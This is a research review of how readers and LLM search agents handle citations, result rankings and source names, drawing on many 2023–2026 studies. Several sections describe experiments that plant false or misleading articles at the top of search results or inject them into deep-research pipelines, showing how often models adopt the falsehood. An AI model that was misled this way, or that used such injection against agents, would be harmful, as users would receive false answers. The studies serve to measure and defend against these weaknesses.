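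In a smaller but more relevant study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even with that instruction, the students seldom used the references. They used them most with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction scores were mostly above 4 out of 5.

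People say they check somewhat more often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey for a publishers' association said they clicked through to links. That can fit with the 1% from browsing data, because someone who clicks once in 50 answers may still be counted as clicking.

Citations influence readers even when they go unopened. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues built a website where people put a question to two anonymous search assistants and voted for the better answer. They collected more than 12,000 votes and found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, then estimated how each kind of citation related to the vote:

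log-odds that answer A wins = difference in the models' strength + 0.29 × extra supporting citations + 0.27 × extra irrelevant citations + other terms

Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. On a normalised scale, each additional unit of supporting citations multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.33, and each additional unit of irrelevant citations by about 1.31. Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other merits.

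If readers go by such signs, then when an answer sets out two positions without weighing them, the order of the positions and the number of links beside each may decide the verdict, rather than the reader's judgement. Readers would then be relying on borrowed trust, as a model does when it relies on search rankings.

### Can readers rely on the citations?

Readers who do open the links need them to lead to the right page. In March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review published a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, making 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article within the first three results.

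The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they declined less often.

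Tracing a quotation is an unusual task, some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, and the researchers ran each query once. Broken links have since become much rarer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. At least 94% of the links from leading models worked, and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the facts in the text only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. More searching made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

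Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which required a citation at the end of a passage to support every uncited sentence before it. Other estimates vary widely. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited page supported about 57% of cited statements in Google's health Overviews. A survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), mentions a study of 98,020 claims in which about 11% lacked sufficient support. The figure depends on the product, the subject and how strict the checker is, but even the most favorable of these estimates leaves about one claim in nine without sufficient support.

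Agnoli and colleagues also found that Overviews omitted citations more often on high-risk health questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). They found no relationship between how well an Overview matched its sources and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. A reader who opens a link and finds the claim there has confirmed that the assistant reported the page correctly, but not that the page is right.

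One remedy is to make checking easier. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to the specific evidence for it and point out contradictions. Since few people open links, the answer itself should include the evidence readers need to weigh the conflicting claims. For the penalty, an assistant could write: "The maximum is $2.5 million, according to the text of the Act. One article gives $8.7 million, but I can't find the compliance review it cites."

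## Do models believe higher-ranked results more, or only read them first?

An assistant can report a disagreement between sources only if it has read both sides. If it repeats a false claim from the top of the search results, it may have opened that page instead of an accurate one lower down (selection), or found an answer there and stopped looking (early stopping). It treated rank as a sign of credibility only if it read both pages and sided with the higher one (belief).

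If the order of results matters only because models choose to open the top ones or stop reading early, it should stop mattering once the model has the full text of every page. If early stopping is the cause, most wrong answers should also come from short runs in which the model never reached the correct page.

### How people treat a ranked list

Researchers asked the same question about people first. *In Google We Trust* (Pan et al., 2007) found that people tended to click on high-ranked results even when independent judges had rated those results the least relevant in the list. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman point out in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024) that the study measured clicks, not trust. People may click on the top result because they expect it to be the best, or only because it takes the least effort to reach. Shuffling the results doesn't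 separate these explanations, because people who don't know about the shuffle can still expect the top result to be the best.

In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters the same web pages about rival candidates in different orders. Voters' opinions moved towards the candidate whose favourable pages came first. But the voters chose what to read, and people are likely to read more of one candidate's pages when those pages are at the top. In a later study, Epstein and colleagues found that warnings about biased results weakened the effect. The warnings may have made people trust the order less or just read further down.

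Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured clicks and trust separately in three experiments with 3,196 American adults. Each person saw a page of ten results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order, and clicked on the result they would use to answer the question. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a result or its source was trustworthy. The researchers highlighted that result on the original page, so its rank was still visible.

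Each step down the list cut the odds of a click by 16%, so the odds at rank 10 were about a fifth of those at rank 1. Trust in accurate results did not vary detectably with rank in any of the experiments.

Unfamiliar sources are a harder test, because people who don't know a source have more reason to rely on its rank. In the second experiment, the researchers used websites that few people recognised, and in the third they also chose questions on which medical sources disagreed. Average trust in accurate results fell from 3.41 in the first experiment to 2.81 in the second and 2.55 in the third, but people still didn't trust higher-ranked results more.

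This seems to contradict Hargittai and colleagues' earlier finding that students considered highly ranked sites more reliable. But Hargittai's team did not shuffle the results, so the higher sites may have looked more reliable for reasons other than their rank.

In the three experiments, people judged results from titles and short extracts, so the ratings don't show which of two conflicting pages they would have believed after reading both. The false results were also easy to recognise. Only 2.6% of the people who saw one clicked on it, and a high position might have helped a subtler falsehood more.

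People may also trust a ranking system as a whole, without trusting its top results much more than the rest. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 21 people compared a keyword-based ranker with a more sophisticated neural one, then examined a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. The neural ranker seemed so competent that participants examined its results less critically, and manipulations went unnoticed. People who trust a ranker this way could be misled by a bad ranking even if they trusted the third result as much as the first.

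### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur ran each of 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article added at the top of the first list of results. With the false article, GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%.

The questions were answerable. People who used the same search tool on a sample of 50 questions got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. The models also had instructions to be sceptical and compare sources.

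Shah and Ozgur kept the questions, the other articles, the search tool and the instructions the same throughout, but they compared a false article at rank 1 with no false article at all. GPT-5's drop of 46.9 points therefore combines the effect of adding a persuasive falsehood with the effect of putting it first. If the same article at rank 8 had cut accuracy to 25%, its presence would account for 40.1 of the points and its high position for 6.8. If it had cut accuracy only to 60%, position would account for 41.8 points. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, and Shah and Ozgur describe over-reliance on top-ranked results as a hypothesis.

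In their records of tool use, GPT-5 averaged 6.45 calls (searches and page reads) per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. If the article had worked mainly by making the model stop early, the average should have fallen. Longer runs could have offset shorter ones, but GPT-5 still made at least five calls on 62% of the questions when the false article was present. It made fewer than five on the other 38% and got 81.8% wrong overall, so more than half of its wrong answers must have come after at least five calls.

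That rules out early stopping as the whole explanation for GPT-5, but the article's text might have persuaded the model from any position.

### Swapping two documents that disagree

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, is the best-known early study of position effects. It placed one document containing the answer among others without it and varied that document's position in the input. Models generally answered best when the document was near the beginning or the end. Because the other documents didn't offer a rival answer backed by equal evidence, the study measures how well models find information in a long input, not which sources they believe. Later work by Florin Cuconasu and colleagues found that position matters less in realistic search results than in artificial tests.

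In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built collections of 19 to 29 documents about invented people and events, including documents that contradicted each other. They then asked questions such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. For that question, the results page listed one document naming Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, one naming Maren Morrow, and one that was irrelevant. Each test had two versions, and between them the researchers swapped only the positions of the correct and incorrect documents.

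The test covered ten models, with up to 200 questions each. In nine of them, putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, so many answers were missing that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

In a second set-up, the models had no search tool. The researchers put all five relevant documents in the input, three supporting the correct answer and two supporting the wrong one, and changed which kind came first. The effect almost disappeared, and only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable rise in wrong answers.

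The table gives both results. For the search runs where the wrong document came first, it then shows how often each model answered wrongly when it had opened the correct document and when it hadn't.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers while searching (points) | Rise with all evidence supplied (points) | Wrong after opening the correct document | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 66% of 181 runs | 100% of 19 |
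| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |

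Opus 5's behavior is consistent with either selecting which results to read or stopping its search early. It opened the correct document in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never gave the wrong answer after opening it.

MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are different. Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Judging by the figures, MiniMax was wrong in about 69% of all runs with the wrong document first and about 3% of all runs with the correct document first. Failing to open the correct document can't explain most of that gap.

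The breakdown is still only suggestive. The models decided which documents to open, so the runs in the two columns may differ in other ways. Even without opening a document, a model could often see part of the name in the nine-word snippet.

### Why the swap had such a large effect

Xiao and Yu allowed each model three calls, enough for one search and two documents. Having to stop there accounted for much of the ranking effect in Opus 5. In an earlier version of the test, models could get past the limit by making several calls at once, and a wrong document at the top raised Opus 5's wrong answers by 7 points. When the limit was strictly enforced, the rise was 36 points. No other model's result changed by more than 8 points between the two versions.

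The limit on calls also created ties. A model that searched once and then opened one document supporting Ashdown and one supporting Morrow had no calls left to discover that the collection contained three documents for Ashdown and two for Morrow.

In a tie, even a tiny preference for the first document can decide the answer. Suppose a model starts with even odds and gives rank 1 a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. The first document's answer then has a probability of 50.2%, and a model that always gives the more probable answer will choose it every time. Swapping the documents would change the model's error rate by 100 percentage points, even though it gave rank almost no weight. MiniMax's 66 points therefore show how often order decided the answer, but are little guide to how strong a piece of evidence order could have outweighed.

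Many models declined to choose when there was a tie. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its search runs, which is why the effect of ranking on it looks small. When the wrong document came first, it gave an answer in about 17 of 198 runs, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 declined in about two-thirds of their runs, and Opus 5 in 3%.

The documents were also very short, typically 17 or 18 words, so a model had little besides their order as a reason to prefer one to another. A real page may have a date, an author and references to judge by. Order might matter less with real pages, but we can't tell from this experiment how much less.

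Order had almost no effect when models were given all the evidence, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Models in that set-up didn't have to search, and they could see that the evidence favoured Ashdown by three documents to two. Either difference could explain the result, and Xiao and Yu warn that the two set-ups aren't a matched comparison.

A count of wrong answers can also miss an effect of document order on correct ones. With all the evidence supplied, GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 141 of 200 runs when a correct document came first and in 125 when a wrong one did. It declined to choose in almost all the other runs. For GLM-5 the figures were 73 and 60. These gaps may be due to chance, but they are also consistent with a modest effect of order.

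### Rank and timing in research reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested rank in longer tasks. They used two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, that search repeatedly and then write a report. Each system ran with three models on 100 tasks. The researchers added as many as three misleading documents, all supporting the same false conclusion, to the material the systems could retrieve. They counted reports that endorsed this conclusion as adopting it, but not reports that only mentioned it.

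The misleading documents' positions in the results list changed, while the retrieval settings and the pool of misleading documents stayed the same. Reports adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when these documents were at the front of the list, 64.5% when they were at the back, and 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance to the query. None of the six combinations of system and model varied by more than 6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found no effect of rank.

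With 600 reports per placement, the test could have missed an effect of a few points, but not one near the 66 points that Xiao and Yu found for MiniMax. One likely reason for the difference is that these systems don't have to choose between two pages. DeerFlow keeps retrieved documents in its notes and passes them to the component that writes the report, so a document ranked last of ten can still be used.

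The kind of conflict also differed. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, and genuine pages rarely deny the existence of something nobody has heard of. In those tasks, the systems may not have seen any direct contradiction that rank could help resolve. Zhu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a false document can mislead a system even when it ranks low, but weaker evidence about what happens when two pages contradict each other.

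Timing had a much larger effect than rank. The system adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the documents appeared in the first search and 44.2% when they could appear in later searches. The rate rose to 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the system wrote its report, even though the researchers put them at the bottom of the final results list.

When a false document appears early, later searches can turn up evidence that contradicts it or crowds it out. The effect was clearest in WebThinker, which adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports after early exposure and 87.7% after late exposure. DeerFlow's rates were 53.3% and 83.3%. The defences the researchers tried reduced adoption but did not eliminate it.

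Zhu and colleagues also separated retrieval from acceptance, in a comparison of the two systems that didn't vary rank. Nobody adopts a false conclusion from a document they never received, so:

share of reports that adopt it = share of tasks that retrieve it × share of those tasks that then adopt it

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker's figure was 0.72 × 0.764 = 55% and DeerFlow's was 0.94 × 0.809 = 76%. Most of the gap came from how often each system retrieved the misleading documents. With Qwen3.5-397B, the systems retrieved them about equally often, and the gap between 50% and 60% came from how they used the documents after retrieving them. Two systems can differ in their final answers because one retrieves more misleading documents or because one is more likely to be misled by them.

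### Which sources get the credit

Citation studies offer more data on rank, but they measure which sources models credit. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web for 129 everyday questions, with five results per search. The model cited 85.1% of the documents it first saw at rank 1 and 42.8% of those it first saw at rank 5.

Page quality could explain part of that gap, as it could for the decline that Chen and Koudas found in ChatGPT's citations. Selvam and Ghosh therefore looked for pairs of documents in the same results list that supported the same fact. They swapped the two documents, kept the rest of the conversation the same and had the model answer again. They also tested two layouts for one document in each pair and averaged the results.

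In 113 pairs, the higher position raised a document's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points. This was one of 16 secondary tests, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In 56 new pairs, the effect was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −5.4 to +5.4).

The 42.3-point gap covers all the documents, but the swaps cover only matched pairs, so the three figures don't divide the gap exactly between quality and order. They do show that a raw decline in citations is a poor guide to how much a model favours high ranks.

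Longer moves gave similarly inconsistent results. Moving a document across the whole list, between ranks 1 and 5, made a difference of 30 points in ten pairs from the main test but almost no difference in nine pairs from the second test.

Chance strongly affects which documents a model cites in a single answer. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 answer again with nothing changed, it reversed 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document. A citation that disappears after one swap of two sources is therefore very weak evidence that their order matters.

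*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. The researchers, who work at the software company Sprinklr, gave six models two product reviews at a time and recorded which one each answer cited first. They ran 252,000 trials on 18 features of the reviews, and 7,200 of those trials tested position.

In the position trials, the review listed first almost always won. The estimated odds were at least 1,795 to 1 for every model, or a probability above 99.9%. Estimates this extreme show only that the outcome was nearly certain, so the exact number isn't important.

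The two reviews in each position trial matched in their facts, so the models again had no factual reason to prefer either one. Other trials show that content could outweigh position. When only one review was about the right product, most models chose it almost every time. Each review came first in half of those trials, so these models must also have chosen the relevant review when it came second.

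These results probably differ from Selvam and Ghosh's because the answers cited different numbers of sources. About 86% of the answers in Vishwakarma and colleagues' trials cited only one page, so they couldn't cite both of two equally good reviews. GPT-5.4's answers typically contained 29 citations to six documents, so they could cite both documents in a pair, and order had much less effect on which were cited.

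Neither study tests belief, because the paired documents agreed on the facts.

### Shopping agents

Shopping experiments can separate looking at an option from choosing it. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The models searched more extensively than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank affected them less. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern Wadi and Ma liken to *Lost in the Middle*.

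Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. Every model that put middle listings at a disadvantage did so less with more effort. A model's sensitivity to rank can therefore depend on a setting that the user may never see.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found that a product's position on the page had a large effect on whether AI agents bought it. The effect varied by model, and removing the page's visual layout didn't reliably eliminate it. Its direction and size can change when a provider updates its model, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

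An agent's purchases are weak evidence of what it believes. An agent loses nothing by buying the first of two equally good kettles, but if two pages give different penalties for the same offence, picking the first can mean giving a false answer. Wadi and Ma's results are most useful as evidence that rank affects what agents inspect, even when agents inspect more than people do.

### Selection, early stopping or belief?

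The table sets out what each experiment changed and which explanation its result supports.

| Study | What changed | Result | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Order of search results | People clicked on high results even when they were less relevant | Selection |
| Epstein and Robertson | Order of pages about candidates | Voters' opinions followed the order | Selection or belief |
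| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Order of ten results | Odds of a click fell 16% per place; trust didn't change | Selection, and evidence against belief |
| Shah and Ozgur | False article at rank 1 or absent | GPT-5 fell from 65.1% to 18.2% correct | None, because rank didn't vary; early stopping can't explain all of it |
| Xiao and Yu, while searching | Order of two conflicting documents | Wrong answers rose 7.6 to 66 points in nine of ten models | Selection or early stopping for Opus 5; belief in near-ties for MiniMax and Sol |
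| Xiao and Yu, all evidence supplied | Which document came first | Almost no rise in wrong answers in nine of ten models | Evidence against a strong effect on belief |
| Zhu and colleagues | Place of false documents in the list | 66.2%, 65.5% and 64.5% adoption | Evidence against both selection by rank and belief |
| Selvam and Ghosh | Order of two agreeing documents | Citation rose 7.9 points, then 0.0 | Little effect on credit; no test of belief |
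| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Order of two matching reviews | First-listed review almost always cited first | Order as a tie-breaker for credit; no test of belief |
| Wadi and Ma | Position of product listings | Lower listings inspected less; choice affected mainly at low effort | Selection, plus some effect on choice |

Selection has the broadest support, since it appears in people, in shopping agents and in some of the search runs. Opus 5 is a clear case of early stopping, because its errors depended heavily on the limit on calls. Belief has the narrowest support. The best evidence is that MiniMax and Sol followed the order after opening the correct document, but the documents they had read were evenly balanced.

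Order mattered most when the options were nearly equal and the model had to pick one. It mattered much less when the model could use several sources or when the evidence clearly favoured one side. A model can therefore have a position effect of 50 points or more in one experiment and almost none in another, even if it treats rank the same way in both.

A better test would measure how much evidence it takes to outweigh a high rank. An experimenter could give the model the full text of two pages, with the one reporting an $8.7 million penalty first and the one reporting $2.5 million second. The experimenter would then add independent pages that support $2.5 million, one at a time, until swapping the first two pages no longer changed the answer. If one extra page with a likelihood ratio of 4 were enough, the model would be giving rank a weight below 4.

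Xiao and Yu come closest to testing this in the runs where they gave the models all the evidence. When three documents supported the right answer and two supported a wrong one, nine of the ten models almost never gave the wrong answer, whichever kind came first. Top placement seems to have influenced those nine models less than one additional document of about 17 words.

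## Do the sources that models prefer deserve it?

Once a model has read all the evidence, the order of the documents usually has little effect on its answer, but changing the name of a document's source can alter the answer a lot, even if the text stays the same. Journalists recommend giving weight to the source, but this helps only if the favored sources are right more often than the others.

### Invented sources and equally plausible facts

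Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much the type of source affects a model's choice between two claims when nothing else separates them. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions by changing one fact at a time about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. In one pair, Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one description and on 14 August 1987 in the other. When the descriptions had no sources, the models chose the altered facts about half the time, so neither version looked more plausible.

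The researchers invented the sources too. There were government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, ordinary people, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had to choose between the two facts. The measure of preference is how much an answer's probability changes when the sources appear:

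preference for source X over source Y = P(X's answer, with sources) − P(the same answer, without sources)

Suppose the probability a model gives 1986 rises from 50% to 75% when the prompt attributes 1986 to the registry and 1987 to a social media user. The preference is 25 percentage points. The odds have risen from 1:1 to 3:1, so the model is treating the registry's word as three times as strong as the user's. The researchers averaged the preference over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first description couldn't produce a preference.

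Every model preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers and newspapers to individuals, and 11 of the 13 put both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All the models also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference disappeared, so large numbers alone don't explain it. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

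Without sources, nothing in the prompt indicated which birth date was right, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%. Adding sources made little difference for most models.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 15 contrasts and 13 models, the stated preference was usually stronger than the preference shown in the models' choices. In 38 of the 195 cases, it significantly reversed. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, sided with younger people when choosing between facts but named older people as more credible. Developers therefore can't rely on asking a model which sources it favours.

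### Repetition reverses the order

A claim from a weak source can override one from a stronger source if it appears twice in the model's input. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's answer with a conflicting answer from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (points) | Favoured source |
|---|---|---|
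| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

An extra copy of the table changed the result, even though the same two users supported the claim either way. A second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as a second user.

Two users who found the date independently should count for more than one user, but a second copy of the same user's claim should add no weight.

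Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. The researchers then gave Gemma-3-4B further training. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, saw each pair of tables once. The student, the copy in training, saw the same pair both with and without a repeated table. The training minimised:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

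D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The loss is lowest when the student answers as if it had seen each table only once.

The training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points when a claim attributed to a government agency conflicted with a claim that had no source. The preference for the agency fell only from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The method also worked on types of source left out of the training.

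This training makes the model more consistent, but the student copies the teacher's preferences whether or not they are sensible. Before training, Gemma-3-4B preferred a government agency to a social media user by only 3.4 points. Starting from even odds, that moves the odds to about 1.15 to 1 in the agency's favor, which seems far too low for a civil registry's record of a birth date.

### Real names on the same text

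Real sources have reputations that a model may have learned in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on news outlets, academic journals and online shops. They gave each model two texts with the same content but different source names and asked which was better or, for news, which met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have chosen each source half the time. The larger models had strong preferences, especially among news outlets, and largely agreed with one another.

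Some of the preferences were sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. Models also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

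Other results are harder to defend. Models gave different weight to a source's age depending on whether the prompt stated its age or its founding date. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its handle on X. If recognition depends this much on wording, an impostor with a familiar-looking name could benefit.

When two texts have the same content, preferring the better-known source isn't necessarily a mistake, because the name is the only evidence for choosing between them. Khan and colleagues ran a more demanding test with real news. For each of 3,855 events, they had models choose one of three articles collected by the website AllSides: one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. They hid the outlets' names in some runs and swapped them in others.

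Outlet names had a large effect. Models tended to pass over right-leaning articles, but often chose them when the articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning content may therefore be a preference for certain outlets. The experiment measured which articles the models chose, not which were accurate, so it can't show whether those outlets deserved the advantage.

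Telling models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. Instructions about what to look for worked better. When GPT-4.1-Nano had to choose between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time, and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price.

### When the better item comes from the wrong site

In ordinary searches, models may choose one site more often because its results are better. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) accounted for this in a test of 12 models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. A separate model, which couldn't see the sites' names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result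 appeared once in every position.

All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided its competitor Expedia. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer.

These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them.

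| Site offering the worse item | Site offering the better item | Worse item chosen (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The items in these pairs could also differ in ways that the requirements didn't cover, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the name. To test that effect, the researchers took pairs that met the same requirements and swapped the sites' names without changing the text. Giving an item a preferred site's name instead of an avoided one's raised its chance of winning by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for research papers and 3 to 24 for hotels.

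The models may have learned these preferences from real differences in quality, because sites whose items met more requirements tended to have higher preference scores. To test this explanation, the researchers trained three models to choose between products from made-up sites. When one site supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that site's product 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the site supplied the better product in half the training pairs, they chose its product about half the time.

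This is a form of double counting. A site's record helps a buyer guess whether a product meets a requirement when the listing doesn't mention it. If the listing shows that the product meets the requirement, the record adds nothing on that point.

Agents sometimes used the site's name in place of missing information. When a listing gave no price, they justified choosing a preferred site by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred site about 94% of the time, so missing prices explain only part of its behaviour. Some of the remaining preference could be reasonable, since shops also differ in things like refunds and delivery.

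Telling the models that the site had no bearing on price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap lowered the preference by 7 to 23 points. But that claim lowers the preference whether or not it is true, so it is a risky remedy.

### How models' ratings compare with experts'

Expert ratings of news outlets are a rough check on whether a model favours the right sources. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1. They later updated the study with nine models from 2024. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.50 with combined expert ratings compiled by Lin and colleagues, and 0.79 with one another.

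If two models' ratings were correlated only because each partly matched the experts' ratings, the correlation between them would be about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The actual correlation is much higher, so the models must have much in common that the expert ratings don't capture, probably because they learned from much of the same text. Agreement among three assistants about a source is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters.

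Yang and Menczer gave the models the option to label a site as unfamiliar. Larger models did so more often, mainly for less popular sites, while smaller ones were more likely to guess and make mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Only 40.9% of the sites got a rating from every model, and the correlations of 0.50 and 0.79 cover only those sites.

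A model can also give a site a low rating because it has too little information about the site. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes Llama 3.3 doing this with gooddaytemple.com. The rating service Media Bias/Fact Check also rates that site low, but the same reasoning would count against any trustworthy new site.

Compared with the experts, seven of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's audit favored left-leaning American outlets over right-leaning ones. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude could cite ten outlets and mostly chose the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN. Those choices don't show bias on their own, because the outlets may differ in quality. Yang and Menczer's comparison is stronger evidence because it accounts for the experts' view of each outlet, though any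 bias the experts have would affect it.

A newer test matched expert opinion more closely, but covered far fewer outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed a model screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight newspapers and broadcasters. The model's judgements correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting, though with only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the experts' order.

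The outlet's name influenced the model about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence in the article. But the question was whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source", which is mainly about the outlet, so a careful reader might also answer it mostly from the name.

How a model rates an outlet is also different from how much the outlet's claims change the model's answers. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that one of 132 real news sites gave a particular figure, and asked again. The size of the change in the model's answer correlated at 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

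Those correlations mix answers on very different scales, which could hide an effect, but comparisons within the same question gave much the same result. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, did no better. The models did have some information about the sites, since their own ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts'.

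These weak effects are compatible with the strong preferences in the other experiments. Schuster and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, mostly used claims or texts of equal merit, so a small preference could decide the answer, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' models had to weigh a news site against their own first answer. Two news sites are also more alike than a civil registry and an unknown social media user.

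The expert ratings have problems too. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) criticise the service's ratings as one person's opinions. Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility score gives up to 4 points for factual reporting, 3 for lack of political bias, 2 for high traffic and 1 for being at least ten years old. A score of 6 or more counts as high credibility.

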